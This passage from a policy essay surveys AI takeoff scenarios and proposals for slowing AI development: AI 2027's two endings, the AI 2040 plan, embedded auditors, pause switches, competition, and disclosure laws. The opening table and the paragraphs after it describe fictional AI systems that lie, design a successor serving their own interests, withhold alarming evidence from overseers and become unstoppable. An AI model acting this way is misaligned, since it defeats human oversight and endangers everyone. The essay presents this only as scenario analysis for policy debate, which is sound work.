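| Agent-4 | Quick fixes remove the warning signs, and it designs a successor that serves its own interests | Staff cut off its copies' shared memory, catch them in contradictory lies and shut them down |
| Next system | Agent-5, which people cannot understand and soon rely on | Safer-1, which speeds up research much less but reasons in plain English |
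| Outcome | Human extinction | People keep control, but a small group holds enormous power |

Both endings begin with the same AI, the same evidence and the same rival. If two members changed their votes, the committee would slow down instead of racing. In this scenario, a superintelligence becomes unstoppable because people decide to continue.

Even after the vote, the committee has months to change its mind before the system becomes unstoppable. In December 2027, people could probably still "pull the plug" on Agent-5 if they tried. But officials have come to depend on its advice, and it makes sure the committee never sees alarming evidence. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning.

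A story can't show that a real committee would have this much power. Kokotajlo and colleagues finished the race ending first, then needed several attempts to write the more hopeful ending, which they added because they wanted to show that outcome too. They also think it very plausible that nobody would catch a system like Agent-4, in which case the vote would never take place.

The two-month lead matters too. *Thoughts on AI 2027* objects that the real companies are much closer together, partly because researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs. A later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two American rivals, each one month behind. If a company in that position stopped for two months, it would lose the lead, and the others might build the same kind of system anyway.

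### *AI 2040*: a plan for going slower

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan for slowing all developers down. In its scenario, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the delay, it would have arrived in 2030.

Daniel Kokotajlo explained the plan in a podcast interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). It has four principles:

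- Buy time. Governments prevent an intelligence explosion and allow AI research to advance only at a more normal pace.
- Make research transparent. Companies publish how they train their models and what they are doing with their research chips.
- Spread AI widely. Other companies and countries catch up, so that no small group has far better AI than everybody else.
- Keep the process reversible. If the agreement breaks down, countries destroy the data centres they have built since it began.

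The two governments would not have to trust each other, because about 99% of the computing power used for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare and inspect. The first checking devices would cost less than $10 billion, and would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Kokotajlo's team thinks that a secret project running on smuggled chips would be too slow to keep up.

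The slowdown would still feel very fast. By 2032 or 2033, the economy grows about 85% in a year. In the mid-2030s, development pauses with AI already better than top human experts. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a dividend paid to every citizen replaces lost wages.

The plan estimates a 5–20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. These figures imply only a 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe. He recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

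*Additional research for Plan A* reports an objection from Tom Davidson, who built several of the takeoff models, that the plan would pile up "dry tinder". The world would keep adding chips while the agreement stopped companies from using them for an intelligence explosion. If the agreement then collapsed, the explosion would be faster than the one it had prevented. At the recent growth rate of about 3.3-fold a year, the stock of chips would be about 11 times as large after two years and almost 120 times after four.

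The promise to destroy new data centres answers this objection only if governments keep it. A country that has just seen the agreement fail and expects a race has a strong reason to hold on to every chip. Limiting the number of chips from the start would be safer and easier to enforce, but it would give up more of the economic growth that makes the plan attractive.

The group has since suggested that the United States could begin slowing AI development alone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and could also steal American methods. One proposal is to make companies use 80% of their computing power for customers and 20% for research. A company that now uses half of its computing power for research would have to cut the amount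 it uses for research by 60%.

### What Chan, Hinton and their co-authors propose

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed measures that governments could start on without a treaty. The group includes Pachocki, Clark, and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They argue that an intelligence explosion would begin out of public view and move faster than lawmakers do, so governments should start collecting information now and prepare powers to use if the evidence becomes more worrying.

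Companies would have to give governments and auditors the figures on software progress and research spending that Cunningham and colleagues want published. They would also have to report how much of their research is done by AI, how they decide to expand internal use of a model, and any incidents involving the model.

**Embedded auditors** would be independent inspectors working inside the leading companies, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors already do at nuclear power plants. They could test a model before the company's own staff start using it, whereas most safety checks come before public release. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic are a useful precedent, but Anthropic invited METR and could decide what was published. With a legal right of access, auditors would not need a company's invitation.

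Governments could limit how fast AI abilities may increase, but this would be hard to enforce with today's measurements. If the limit were twice the pace of 2024 and 2025, for example, METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace would be close to it, but too uncertain to show whether the company had exceeded it. A company might also make its models look weaker by choosing which tests to run. A limit on research chips would be easier to check, although better software would gradually make it less effective.

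Governments, data-centre operators and AI companies could prepare ways to pause particular AI research jobs. This could stop work on the next AI while hospitals and other customers keep using the one they rely on. The operator would need to know which jobs were research and have a switch that the AI could not reach. Chan and colleagues also suggest running some tests on computers with no outside connection.

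Governments could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favourite. Separate auditors and published rules would make this harder but not impossible.

Pachocki and Clark's support for these proposals is significant because the rules would apply to their own employers, OpenAI and Anthropic. But they wrote in a personal capacity, so neither company has promised to follow them.

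### Does competition make stopping impossible?

Many people in the industry say they can't stop because someone else would carry on. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher who says companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

Suppose a company thinks its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and its rival's would have a 20% chance. If stopping only means the rival builds one first, stopping doubles the danger. The rival may believe the same thing with the numbers reversed, so both continue.

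In early 2026, after Anthropic refused the US Defense Department on safety grounds, the department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

The argument is strong against one company stopping for good while the rest continue, but much weaker against all of them stopping together. If both companies in the example waited and used the time to reduce the risk to 5%, each would be better off by its own estimate. They might still fail to agree because each would worry that the other would cheat, but inspections can reduce that problem.

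The argument also assumes that the winner would control the AI it built. Kokotajlo points out that a country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to blow up by accident, but he thinks that under current conditions its AI would more likely than not turn against it. If he is right, winning the race would not protect the country.

#### A small number of developers

Agreements are easier to reach when few parties have to sign them, and only a handful of companies build the leading models. Some of their leaders have asked for common limits. Altman publicly praised Pachocki's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that democratic governments, rather than any single laboratory, should decide the pace of AI.

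Such statements are easy to make while no government is about to act on them. OpenAI's delay of Astra is better evidence, because the company slowed down when its main rival saw no need to. But a company that accepts a delay of a few weeks might refuse a two-year delay, especially if it has promised investors rapid growth.

#### Chips

A government that controls the supply of advanced chips can slow a company whether or not the company agrees. AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make American companies slow down, with almost no preparation. Controlling chips would not help much against a new method that needed only a few of them, such as the one Steven Byrnes expects. For today's methods, though, chip control is the strongest reason to doubt that competition makes stopping impossible.

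#### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are four months behind the best private ones, according to a May 2026 estimate cited by Chan and colleagues. If every leading American company stopped development, developers of open models might catch up by the following autumn or sooner, and nobody could then recall the downloaded copies.

However, they could not get much further by copying, because there would be no better model to copy. They would have to make their own discoveries, with their own chips. A stop of a few months would therefore be fairly safe even without China's agreement, but a stop of several years would need either that agreement or very effective limits on chips.

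#### Disclosure laws

Lawmakers have already imposed some duties on developers despite the competition. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027. The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers.

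None of these laws is designed to detect a takeoff. Chan and colleagues find that the existing reporting rules either don't properly cover companies' internal use of AI for research, or don't specify which measurements companies must report. A company could probably obey these rules while telling the public very little about how much its research had sped up. A power to restrict sales also has little obvious effect on a model the company never sells.

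The deadlines could also be too long in a fast takeoff. At ten times the normal pace, 15 days would bring five months of progress.

A proposed US federal framework has similar gaps. It would require developers to submit models to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and developers could release a model anyway if the centre missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) adds that "critical safety incident" will be hard to define. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, officials still had no settled definition of the incidents it covers.

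These laws show that governments can regulate the leading companies while they compete. Whether they will go further depends on politics. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists obstacles to *AI 2040*, including a gridlocked Congress, tensions with China, and an administration that had only recently come round to the idea of AI safety.

### The case against slowing down

Even a successful slowdown would have serious drawbacks. Chan and colleagues think faster AI progress could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. If a treatment would save 100,000 lives a year, delaying it for five years would result in half a million preventable deaths. Someone who thinks the risk of losing control is very small, or that waiting would not reduce it, has a good reason to oppose any delay.

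Waiting may also improve safety less than it seems. Researchers learn about the faults of advanced models by studying them, and better models can help with safety research. Kokotajlo doubts that people without AI help could solve the problem in ten years, but he thinks a large number of trustworthy AIs doing research might solve it in a few. So he doesn't want to freeze AI at its present level, and his disagreement with many opponents of a slowdown is about how far to go before pausing.

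A slowdown could also give power to people who might misuse it. Inspectors would learn valuable secrets, and a government that could stop any AI project could use that power against its critics. A reader of *AI 2040* argued that politicians who believed in superintelligence would take over the private companies developing it. That would give one government the concentrated power the plan is supposed to prevent.

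These are better arguments against a long halt than against inspections and preparation. Inspections would not delay any medicine by much, and a prepared way to pause an experiment has few downsides until somebody uses it. Fist, Khan and colleagues look for such measures in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, after examining an open letter in which AI company employees asked governments to "pace" development. If the self-improvement loop turns out to be weak, these measures will have wasted some money and staff time, but if it is strong, a government without them would have to design its response during the takeoff.
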